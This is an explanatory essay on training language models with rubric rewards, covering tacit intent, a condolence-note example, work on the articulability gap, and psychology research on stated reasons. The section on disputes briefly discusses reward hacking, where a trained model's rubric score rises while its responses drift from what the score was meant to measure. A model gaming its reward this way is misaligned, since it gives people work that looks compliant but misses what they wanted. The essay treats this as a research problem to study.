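# Tacit intent and rubric rewards: what lists of criteria miss when language models are trained on them

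## What does a rubric reward measure, and what is tacit intent?

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with weights, for scoring a piece of work. The word comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, in ordinary language, that different evaluators can check item by item with the same result. Developers first used rubrics to test models, and more recently have also used them to train models. During training, a second language model checks each response against the rubric, and the score determines which kinds of response the model being trained will produce more often.

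A list of criteria is never complete. Someone who asks for a letter or a medical explanation also wants it to be coherent and have the right tone, and may want things that nobody thought of when writing the list. Tacit intent is what a person wants from a response and would recognise, but has not put into words or cannot.

### Learning a score from choices

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning. The model (the policy) writes responses, each response receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-reward responses more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a short program computes the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. This can be done in mathematics and programming, but no program can check a letter of advice that way.

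For such tasks developers have mostly relied on a preference model. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then add a small output layer to a language model, so that it turns a prompt and a response into one number, and train it to give the chosen response the higher number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual method from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

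$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all the pairs. This loss is about 1.31 when the rejected response leads by one point and about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The trained preference model can then score responses that no person has read, and the policy trains against those scores.

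People who choose between responses need not give reasons, and the preference model outputs none. The score can therefore reflect anything that influenced their choices, including qualities they could not have named. Unfortunately, it can also reflect length and neat formatting. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference models tend to overfit such surface features and annotators' biases, and that they need many comparisons.

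### Scoring against a list

Gunjal and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, put a rubric where the preference model had been. Each prompt $x$ comes with its own $k$ criteria, and criterion $c_j$ has weight $w_j$. A language model acting as judge marks each criterion 1 if the response $\hat{y}$ meets it and 0 if not. The reward is

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

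The reward is the weight earned divided by the weight available. Dividing keeps rewards comparable between prompts with short and long rubrics. A verifiable reward is the special case of one criterion with weight 1.

In this scheme, called explicit aggregation, the judge scores each criterion separately and the formula adds up the verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the whole rubric and the response and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge weighs the criteria itself, so nobody has to choose numerical weights.

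In each round of training, the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt. The judge, which in these experiments is OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, scores each response against the rubric for that prompt. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization then compares the 16 scores and changes the policy so that responses above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. This repeats with the next prompts, for 300 training steps in all.

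Gunjal and colleagues had stronger language models, rather than physicians and scientists, generate most of these rubrics from a reference answer to each question. They instructed the models to write 7 to 20 items per rubric and to label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively, for explicit aggregation.

One of their medical examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric's seven criteria include applying the right formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. All seven are presence-based criteria, which a response meets by including something. Even the pitfall item penalises a response for failing to mention the danger of correcting too fast. One criterion also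 requires the full calculation to come before the reduced dose. None concerns the tone of the answer or whether a worried relative could follow it, although the instructions listed style, empathy and patient-centredness among the things a rubric might cover.

Later work has kept the formula with small changes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the same normalised sum, but has the judge mark all the criteria in one call. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to negative weights. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a response earns the size of that weight by avoiding the fault.

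### What *Rubrics as Rewards* found

Gunjal and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and others on about 20,000 science prompts. They tested the medical copies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring rubrics written by physicians, and the science copies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

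In their main baseline, Direct-Likert, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and the policy trained on that rating. In a second baseline, Reference-Likert, the judge also saw a reference answer. They also included the untrained Qwen model and its instruction-tuned version. Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat Direct-Likert by relative margins of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. (In the July 2025 version, Gunjal and colleagues reported 28% on a subset of HealthBench.) It beat Reference-Likert by a small but consistent margin. A fixed rubric of four general criteria, used for every prompt, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

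A smaller experiment helps show where the gain comes from. Its policies were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and scored on 1,000 others.

| What the policy trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no list | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
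| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone or a reference answer alone adds about eight points to the plain rating, and the two together add twelve. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly surpasses the reference baseline, which overstates a difference of three tenths of a point. The weights made little difference in a further comparison, where the policy scored 37.2% with the full rubric, 38.8% when the judge did not see the importance labels, and 34.9% when the rubric kept only its essential items. The breadth of the list seems to have mattered more.

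These gains are real, but none of the baselines was a preference model. The experiments support the claim that a judge gives a better training signal with a list of criteria than without one. They do not show that using a list works better than learning from human choices, although the paper's introduction presents rubrics as an answer to the faults of preference models.

The tests also have little power to detect what a list omits. HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so a policy trained on one checklist is graded on another, and a quality missing from both does not affect the score. GPQA-Diamond records only whether the final answer is correct. Gunjal and colleagues also tested agreement with human preferences, and judges of every size chose better with a rubric than without. But each of the 3,027 pairs consisted of an answer that clinicians had approved and a copy that another model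 had deliberately made worse, after first writing out its plan for doing so. The faults were not only factual, since they included a colder tone and a muddled structure, but a model could describe them all in advance, and written criteria have the best chance of catching faults of that kind.

### A condolence note

A rubric score and a reader's preference can diverge. Suppose a user asks for a condolence note to a friend, Ruth, whose father has died, and the policy produces these two notes.

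Note A: "Dear Ruth, I was very sorry to hear of the death of your father. I remember meeting him at your wedding. I can bring you dinner on Thursday. Please accept my sincere condolences at this difficult time."

Note B: "Ruth, I can't believe your dad has died. I keep thinking of him at your wedding, dancing with every aunt and then asleep in his coat by the door. He asked me twice that night if you were happy, and I told him yes."

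| Criterion | Weight | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the loss | 3 | met | met |
| Offers specific help | 2 | met | not met |
| Recalls a shared memory | 2 | met | met |
| Stays under 80 words | 1 | met | met |
| Reward | 8 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Note A meets every criterion and reads like a form letter. Ruth would rather have received note B, but training on this rubric makes notes like A more likely relative to notes like B, even though the judge has made no mistake and the criteria are all sensible. Training a preference model on the same pair, with B marked as chosen, would have raised B's score above A's. But the model would have needed many such pairs, and it might have learned only that B is longer and less formal.

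What the rubric lacks is of three kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Some tacit intent consists of requirements that somebody could have put into words but didn't. For example, Ruth's family might not be religious, and the user would hate to send a note with a line about heaven. One more criterion would cover this, but it is hard to think of it before training starts, or to ask the user. Chen and colleagues already call criteria for what users expect but never state "implicit-expectation rubrics".

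Sincerity is harder to turn into a criterion, because Ruth recognises it at once in note B but would struggle to say what it consists of. If the developer adds "uses stock phrases of sympathy" as a fault with weight −2, then under the rule of Mahmoud and colleagues both notes earn 8 points out of 10, because note B gets 2 for avoiding the fault. With a weight of −3, note B wins by 9/11 to 8/11. So a rubric can put the two notes in the right order once somebody has named one symptom of insincerity. A flat note could still avoid all stock phrases without being sincere, though. The developer could write "sounds sincere" instead, but that only names the quality, and the judge has to know already what sincerity sounds like.

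The rest depends on the note as a whole. The father's question about whether Ruth was happy works because the dancing and the coat come before it. Note B would lose most of its force if its sentences were shuffled, but it would still score 6/8. Under explicit aggregation, a met criterion adds the same amount regardless of its position or context, so the offer of dinner adds a quarter of the total even if it interrupts a memory. A criterion such as "reads as one piece" would help, again by leaving the matter to the judge. Under implicit aggregation, the judge has more freedom because it rates the note all at once, but the prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used ties that rating to how well the response satisfies the rubric.

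The three kinds overlap in practice. Part of what makes note B sound sincere is the order in which things come.

### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The term "tacit" comes from Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. Similarly, we can recognise a person at a glance, even though any description we give of him usually fits millions of others. Polanyi mentions that the British police used a slide file of 550 facial features to put together a likeness with a witness's help. The file resembles a rubric for a face, but he notes that the resulting picture serves merely as one clue among others.

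His explanation is that people rely on the parts to attend to the whole. They know each part through what it contributes, and it stops working as a clue when they focus on it by itself. The condolence note's third problem is an example of this. Polanyi still thought that taking a whole apart deepens our understanding of it, provided that we put it back together afterwards. He also observed that instructions succeed only because the pupil uses his own intelligence to discover something the teacher was unable to tell him. Similarly, a judge that has to apply "sounds sincere" must rely on something the criterion doesn't state.

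Polanyi later put the idea in one sentence, "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay, points out that this could mean either that we cannot tell everything at any one time or that some of it can never be told. On the first reading, a longer or better rubric keeps getting closer to what people want, but on the second, there is a point past which it gets no closer.

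In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and that all who succeeded had talked to somebody who had the knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides this knowledge, and tacit knowledge in general, into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but isn't, because people keep secrets or don't realize that someone else needs to be told. Somatic, or bodily, tacit knowledge includes knowing how to ride a bicycle. Collins thinks that it too can be made explicit in principle, since physics can describe how a bicycle stays upright, even if no rider could use the description. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to social groups. His example is a master baker, much of whose work a machine could do, but not the judgment of how far a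 finished loaf may depart from the ideal. Collins thinks that only this last kind cannot be made explicit, and he qualifies that claim with "as far as we can foresee".

The unstated requirement is close to Collins's relational kind. Bodily knowledge has little to do with written responses. Tone looks largely collective, because how familiar a condolence note may be depends on what a particular circle of people would find warm or intrusive, which they learn by living among one another. If Collins is right, unstated requirements should be fairly easy to add to a rubric, but tone should remain hard to capture. He also warns that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them, so a reader who senses that something is missing can't tell from that feeling which kind it is.

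*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that, on Collins's account, a cyclist's knowledge becomes less tacit if a robot somewhere can ride by formula, although nothing has changed for the cyclist. The essay argues that Collins is therefore describing tasks, not what anybody knows. That may well be a fault in a theory of knowledge, but the task is what matters for training a model. Ruth doesn't have to be able to write the missing criterion herself, as long as somebody can, or a language model can work it out from examples of what she and others prefer.

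### What is in dispute

How much a rubric loses can partly be measured. If nearly everything people prefer can be written as criteria, then the condolence rubric was just a poor one. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate the articulability gap, which is how much better a model trained directly on human choices predicts those choices than a model given only stated criteria. They avoid claiming that the gap is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense.

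A second dispute is about how training affects qualities the rubric doesn't list. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it. Reward hacking is the corresponding failure in model training, where the model's score rises while its responses move away from what the score was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues hold that rubric rewards remain proxies for quality, and they distinguish a judge that credits a response for criteria it hasn't met from a rubric that omits important faults. Note A is an example of an incomplete rubric. Goodhart's law also affects preference models, with response length as the familiar example, so it is an open question whether rubrics bring a new risk or the old one in a different form.

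The remaining disagreement is about auditability. Gunjal and colleagues describe preference-based reward functions as opaque and rubrics as interpretable. This is partly right. Anyone can read the four criteria above and see that the offer of dinner decided the result, whereas a preference model would have produced only two numbers. But the list does not show how the judge understood "specific help" or, under implicit aggregation, how much each item counted. It also does not show what the rubric leaves out, which a reader has to know already.

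## How much of human preference can be written down as criteria?

Spangher and colleagues at Stanford University measured the articulability gap in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic peer review, journalism, fiction and humour. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments, which they divided into 42 prediction tasks. About 16 million of the judgments are recorded individually, as decisions, reviews or votes. The rest are recorded as totals, such as the number of likes on a post.

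Spangher and colleagues collected decisions that people had already made outside the study and grouped them by who decides. In a gatekeeper verdict, a decision-maker accepts or rejects a text, as when a conference accepts a paper. In an expert curation, editors or judges pick a few winners from a pool. A community vote adds up the upvotes, follows or citations of many readers. The drawback is that these decisions are somewhat removed from everyday chatbot use, because people don't choose between two replies from an assistant in any of the 42 tasks. Answers on question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow come closest.

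### Programs, criteria and a model trained on choices

For each task, Spangher and colleagues built up to three predictors of the same human decisions.

The program model uses only checks that a computer can run on the text, such as whether a software change breaks tests that used to pass, or how long a story's paragraphs are. The criteria model adds a list of written criteria. A judge (Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google) reads the text and scores it on one criterion at a time, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud. In both cases, another model learns to predict the human decisions from the scores.

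For the full model, Spangher and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, on the texts themselves and the decisions. They trained one version with the criterion scores and one without, and used whichever did better. The judge is a larger language model than Llama-3.1-8B, so size doesn't explain the full model's advantage.

The criteria model stands in for a rubric, but it learns from the decisions how much each criterion should count. It therefore probably predicts these decisions better than would rubrics with weights fixed in advance, like those of Gunjal and colleagues.

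The measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly drawn successful text above a randomly drawn unsuccessful one. Guessing gives .5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Spangher and colleagues treat the full model's lead over .5 as the preference that a model can recover from the text at all, so the share that criteria account for is

$$\text{articulable share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

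and the articulability gap, as a share, is whatever remains.

Programs do badly in some places where one might expect them to do well, such as Mathematics Stack Exchange, another question-and-answer site. Checks of an answer's correctness barely predict whether the asker will accept it, with an AUC of at most .55, while criteria such as a brief, clear argument reach .65 to .66.

### Searching for criteria until they stop helping

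A short or careless list of criteria leaves a large gap, which can make preferences look more tacit than they are. In one humour task, the staff of a television show picked their favourite jokes from a hashtag contest. The initial criteria predicted their picks with an AUC of .529, hardly better than chance, so the picks looked almost entirely tacit. After further rounds of searching for criteria, the AUC rose to .703, against .732 for the full model.

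Spangher and colleagues therefore combined four existing methods for discovering criteria. One of them, AutoMetrics, gives a language model examples of successful and unsuccessful texts and asks what distinguishes them. They then showed the model the texts that the current criteria got wrong and had it propose more criteria. Another method finds patterns in a numerical representation of the texts that correlate with success, and has a language model name them. The lists also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. An automatic procedure then reworded each criterion to help the judge apply it more reliably.

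For story upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt, the criteria model has an AUC of .607 with 8 criteria and .665 with 144. The full model reaches .792, so the 136 additional criteria closed a little under a third of the gap between the 8-criteria model and the full model.

The next criterion might still be the one that matters. To estimate how much the search had missed, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method called capture-recapture from ecology. An ecologist who keeps netting species she has already caught can infer that few are left, whereas a net full of new species suggests many more. Here each round of proposals is a net, and each distinct criterion is a species. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of proposals in the last round that were new, and $G$ the AUC gained by searching. The bound on what remains is then

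$$\text{value of undiscovered criteria} \le G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For story upvotes, $G$ is .015 and $\mu$ is .367, which gives about .009. Even a complete list should then reach only .674.

This works only if a search tends to find the valuable criteria before the minor ones. Spangher and colleagues checked by cutting seven searches short at a total of 30 points and comparing the bound with what later rounds had added. According to a footnote in their paper, the bound held at all 30 points, but the detailed table in the appendix shows it holding at 18, with 2 borderline cases. Most of the failures came in the early rounds. From the third round on, the bound held in 13 of 16 cases. In the story search, it failed after the first two rounds and held from the fourth. The bound is therefore a reasonable guide late in a search, but not a guarantee. For three tasks, including the hashtag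 contest, Spangher and colleagues consider it too wide to settle whether there is a gap.

Even in the final rounds of the searches, roughly 40% to 70% of the proposed criteria were new, but they no longer improved the predictions. Long lists can also contain a lot of repetition. To predict upvotes on jokes, Spangher and colleagues tried an automated rubric writer that researchers at Meta had described in September 2026. Its eight criteria scored .678, compared with .689 for a list of 74. Someone writing a rubric could keep adding sensible criteria for a long time without predicting readers' choices much better.

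### Removing cues that have nothing to do with quality

The gap could also be too large because the full model does too well. For example, stories posted at a good hour may get more votes, and a model that picks up some trace of the hour will predict votes without having learned anything about stories.

Spangher and colleagues looked for such spurious features in several ways. They scrambled the words of a text to see whether a model could still predict the outcome. They checked whether a feature mattered only because it accompanied something else, as when first-person narration may look popular simply because horror prompts attract both first-person stories and votes. Finally, they asked a language model whether each remaining feature concerned the quality of the work or only its circumstances. To test the procedure, they planted false cues, such as a footnote mark on 55% of the successful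 jokes and 15% of the others, and it detected all of them.

When they found a spurious feature, they deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that matched on it, or subtracted its effect from the models' scores. For story upvotes, removing up to 70 such features lowered the full model's AUC by about .05, and the AUC leveled off near .73.

Controlling for length and genre makes a considerable difference. Against the uncorrected AUC of .792, the criteria account for 57% of the recoverable preference, and against the corrected .73, they account for 72%. Spangher and colleagues put the full model's remaining advantage on this task at 34–43%, but the corrected figure implies only 28%. A gap remains either way, though its exact size is uncertain. The correction may also remove too much. Readers may really prefer longer stories or certain genres, and the corrected model predicts only what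 they prefer among stories of similar length and genre.

### How the share varies by field

Spangher and colleagues report in their summary that criteria can capture at least 85% of the recoverable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The figures for individual tasks vary more, ranging from 72% to 92% in coding and from 74% to 92% in mathematics. For citations and story upvotes, they are below 61%.

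The shares in this table come from applying the formula above to the AUCs. The last column adds the bound on undiscovered criteria, and the full model's figure for stories is the uncorrected one.

| What the models predict | Criteria model | Full model | Articulable share | Share with the bound added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a US agency answers a public comment | .791 | .832 | 88% | 92% |
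| Most-read BBC stories | .778 | .823 | 86% | 100% |
| Upvotes on jokes | .721 | .760 | 85% | 93% |
| Acceptance at ICLR, a machine learning conference | .668 | .777 | 61% | no bound |
| Citations of papers | .724 | .884 | 58% | 73% |
| Upvotes on stories | .665 | .792 | 57% | 60% |

For BBC stories, the bound covers the whole gap, so criteria may be able to capture everything. For citations, it could narrow the gap by only about a third.

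Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, and were surprised that written criteria do well on jokes, where programs do poorly. The two strongest criteria for upvotes on jokes are misdirection followed by a reveal, which is a standard comic technique, and "virality/shareability". The second articulates less, since it comes close to asking the judge whether people will like the joke. The judge can answer only because it has learned a lot about what people share online, none of which is in the criterion. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this when they call articulability relative to the judge. The 85% is therefore the share that a capable language model can capture when given a list of short phrases, and a person with the same list but no sense of humour would do much worse.

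The articulable share also varies with who makes the decision. It is highest for expert curations, lowest for community votes and in between for verdicts. In peer review, criteria account for 64% of the recoverable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. One plausible reason is that juries and editors have to defend their selections, which favours qualities they can name.

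But "easier to articulate" can be misleading here, because expert selections are also the hardest decisions for any model to predict. The Wigleaf Top 50, an annual list of the best very short fiction, counts as a task with no gap. The criteria model has an AUC of .605 and the full model .593 at distinguishing the winners from other stories on an expert's longlist. Because both models do poorly, their similar scores are little evidence about whether the guest editor's taste can be put into words. However, low predictability can't explain the whole pattern, since Spangher and colleagues found no correlation across all tasks between the relative gap and how predictable the decisions were.

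The gap also tends to be larger when more people take part in a decision, with a correlation of .46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to groups. A more mundane explanation is also possible, since vote totals depend partly on when a post went up and where it stood in the thread, and the full model may have learned some of this despite the corrections.

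### When the two models pick different texts

A difference in AUC is hard to interpret in practice, so Spangher and colleagues also compared the items that the models ranked first. They used tasks with natural groups, such as all the answers to one question, where people had chosen only some of the items. Selection regret is how much more often the full model's top-ranked item in a group was one that people had chosen. This resembles training, where a reward has to rank several responses to the same prompt.

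| What people chose | Full model's lead in correct picks | Full model right : criteria model right, when their picks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited papers | 17.1 points | 4.4 : 1 |
| Accepted papers | 10.9 points | 2.1 : 1 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 6.7 points | 1.4 : 1 |
| Papers selected for a spotlight | 6.5 points | 1.3 : 1 |
| Upvoted stories | 6.1 points | 1.5 : 1 |

The full model did better in 13 of the 16 tasks where this comparison was possible. Its lead is large on citations, but on stories it picks correctly in about six more groups out of every hundred. That is a smaller gap than one might expect from an articulable share of 57%.

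A small gap in AUC doesn't guarantee small regret either. Accepted answers in mathematics have a smaller articulability gap than answer votes on the same site, but their regret is about five times as large. The difference depends on how close the candidates are to one another, because a slight error in the score can change the winner when several answers are nearly as good. When Spangher and colleagues shortened the lists of criteria, regret grew with the gap, and it made little difference whether they removed the best criteria, the worst or a random selection.

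All of these texts came from people. To test model-written texts as well, Spangher and colleagues generated 18 responses to each prompt, using three language models and six instructions (such as to write casually or with literary ambition). They added human responses and ranked the whole pool with both the criteria model and the full model. On average, the full model's top-ranked response fell at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked response fell at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. They describe this as an analogue of Goodhart's law, in that selecting by stated criteria loses more of the unstated preference than selecting by unstated preference loses of the stated criteria.

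Of 22 stories written for a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice first. Half of the scene was dialogue, and it had full marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The full model gave a higher rank to a first-person account without dialogue, which had full marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff. This difference seems to be general. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model tended to rank stories higher for escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the full model for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

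The experiment suggests Goodhart's law but doesn't demonstrate it. It involved no reinforcement learning, only a single choice from a small pool, and Spangher and colleagues leave a training run to future work. No human readers said which of the generated stories they preferred, so the full model's rankings might be wrong. Some asymmetry is also expected because, as Spangher and colleagues point out, the full model can learn whatever the criteria measure. Its top choice will therefore usually satisfy many of the criteria, while the criteria model can't take account of anything else the full model has learned. The necromancer example shows no asymmetry, because each model ranked the other's top choice about tenth.

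### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues link the gap to tacit knowledge only by ruling out other explanations. Several of their tests are convincing. Better wording of the criteria added at most .05 to the AUC, and a better judge would have changed it by at most .031. Other ways of combining the scores, including some that let criteria interact, made no difference.

They also tried to predict the full model's scores from the criteria, but the correlation was only .56. For story upvotes, they then took the part of the full model's score that the criteria could not predict and added it to the criteria model. This raised the AUC from .665 to .773, closing 85% of the gap to the full model. So the full model uses information about these stories that the 144 criteria do not capture, and reweighting the criteria would not recover it.

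It is less clear what the criteria miss. Two annotators looked at texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria model did, and compared them with texts where the gap was small. In 62% of the high-gap texts, they found qualities in the writing itself, most often clarity or a twist. In 22%, they found qualities that depend on comparison with other texts, mainly novelty.

These qualities all have names, and the annotators could spot them but often found it difficult to describe them any further, much as Ruth could recognise sincerity in the condolence note. Novelty is different because it depends on which other stories the readers know. A judge that scores one story at a time cannot compare it with the rest of the forum, whereas the full model has trained on thousands of the forum's stories. Spangher and colleagues reasonably regard this knowledge as part of what a newcomer absorbs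 from a community, but it means that part of the gap may come from missing information. A judge given a few hundred earlier stories might apply the criterion "is original" quite well.

Other limitations affect the size of the gap. No domain expert wrote a rubric for this study. An experienced fiction editor might state a criterion missing from both the automated methods and the 53,413 collected criteria, although her rubric would have to do better than the estimated upper bound to change the conclusion. Spangher and colleagues trained each full model only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs, and a few of the test sets were small. They advise against relying on gaps smaller than about .02.

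The error may also go the other way, making the articulable share too high, because the share compares criteria with what one small language model could learn, which is not everything that people prefer. In peer review, the ratings of half of a paper's reviewers predict its acceptance with an AUC of .881, far above the full model's .777. The full model was also still improving with more data on two tasks where this was tested, so a stronger model might reveal a larger gap.

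### Turning choices back into principles

Stories and academic papers differ from the data that developers use to train chatbots. Two other studies try to summarise in words the choices people make between chatbot responses.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model gives feedback according to a list of principles (a constitution), by starting from the feedback and deriving the list. A language model reads each pair of responses along with the human choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to all the pairs, and the principles that predict the most choices correctly, net of mistakes, form the constitution. A language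 model then tries to reconstruct people's choices using the constitution, to test how much of their preferences it captures.

This test is not very informative on ordinary data, because a model such as GPT-4o already agrees with most human choices without a list of criteria (a constitution). Findeis and colleagues therefore flipped the labels in the AlpacaEval dataset, so that the response people had rejected counted as the preferred one. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the flipped choices. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the choices in 65 new pairs. In a larger version, with 324 pairs for deriving the constitution and 324 for testing it, agreement was 34% without the constitution and 61% with it.

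A short list can evidently convey a lot, even when it contradicts the judge's default preferences. But simply reversing GPT-4o's usual verdicts would have matched about 73% of the flipped choices in the smaller test, so the list lost some of the information already in those verdicts. The result also depended on the judge, as GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles. Findeis and colleagues call the constitution a lossy compression of the data and recommend an ordinary preference model where accuracy is critical.

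Some of the recovered principles are ones few people would put in a rubric. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" correctly predicted about 57% of the choices it applied to on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. On AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to only about one pair in eight, but it was right for 73% of those pairs. People can put a preference into words and still not want to train a model on it. A rubric that leaves out the preference for padding will predict human choices less well, but it may be better to train on.

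In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven preference datasets. They represented each response as a list of numbers and, for each pair, subtracted one response's numbers from the other's. They then trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference with 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair. A language model examined pairs with high values of a feature and described it in words, such as "refuses user's request" or "uses Markdown-style formatting".

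A simple statistical model using only these features predicted human choices with an average AUC of .672, against .766 for a preference model. Averaged over the datasets, the simple model achieved 67% of the preference model's improvement over chance. An earlier related paper, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, also found that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets.

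The 67% is close to the shares for fiction and peer review, but it measures something slightly different because the predictions use the features' numerical values, not their descriptions. Movva and colleagues checked that each description they kept correlates with its feature, but they note that a short description rarely captures a feature completely. A judge given only the 32 descriptions might therefore recover less. On the other hand, 32 features are a very short list, although longer lists brought little improvement. Movva and colleagues also removed mathematics and coding questions, where correctness would have dominated the choices.

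They also found conflicting preferences across the datasets. For example, Reddit users favour jokes and informal language, while annotators in two of the other datasets dislike them. Users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) strongly disfavour refusals, while annotators of another dataset prefer the model to deflect unethical requests. A rubric that accurately describes one group's preferences could therefore be wrong for another group, even if none of those preferences are tacit.

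### Can people state their own reasons?

All of these methods infer criteria from choices. Most rubric writers instead ask themselves or an expert what makes a response good. How well this works depends on whether people know why they prefer things.

Movva and colleagues have some evidence on this from annotators who wrote down why they preferred a response. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the features that distinguished the two responses, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that did not distinguish them. The stated reasons clearly contain information about the choices, but many matched none of the distinguishing features. Some of those explanations may have been too brief.

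Psychologists have debated the question since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know* in 1977. In one experiment they describe, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments and give reasons that seem plausible.

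Later work has both supported and qualified this. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people failed to notice, and many explained a choice they had not made. In a 2014 critical review, Ben Newell and David Shanks objected that the stocking experiment may not show much. If shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one, then position affected them only through that comparison, and they were right to say they hadn't chosen by position.

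Wilson and Jonathan Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991) tested whether giving reasons changes the preference itself. When students simply tasted five strawberry jams, their ratings had a correlation of .55 with those of trained tasters. Among students who first had to analyse their reasons, the correlation was only .11. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit. But the effect depends on the task. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts that they could work out step by step.

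That contrast suggests that experts can state reliable criteria for a dosage calculation more easily than for a condolence note. It also makes rubrics harder to test. If annotators read a list of criteria before they compare two responses, they may give more weight to what it mentions, and their choices will agree with the rubric partly because they have read it. Spangher and colleagues avoided this by using decisions that people had made without any researcher asking for their reasons.

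## Does scoring item by item lose coherence, tone and judgment?

Even with good criteria, a developer has to combine many separate verdicts into one score, which explicit aggregation does by adding them up. Coherence, tone and judgment are the qualities most likely to suffer when a judge scores one item at a time, because they depend on how the parts of a response fit together.

### What a weighted sum assumes

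Take a rubric with two criteria. The total weight is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the score comes down to

$$s = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2$$

where each $c$ is again 1 or 0. A response that meets the second criterion gains $w_2$ whether or not it meets the first. The sum therefore assumes that the value of each item is independent of the others.

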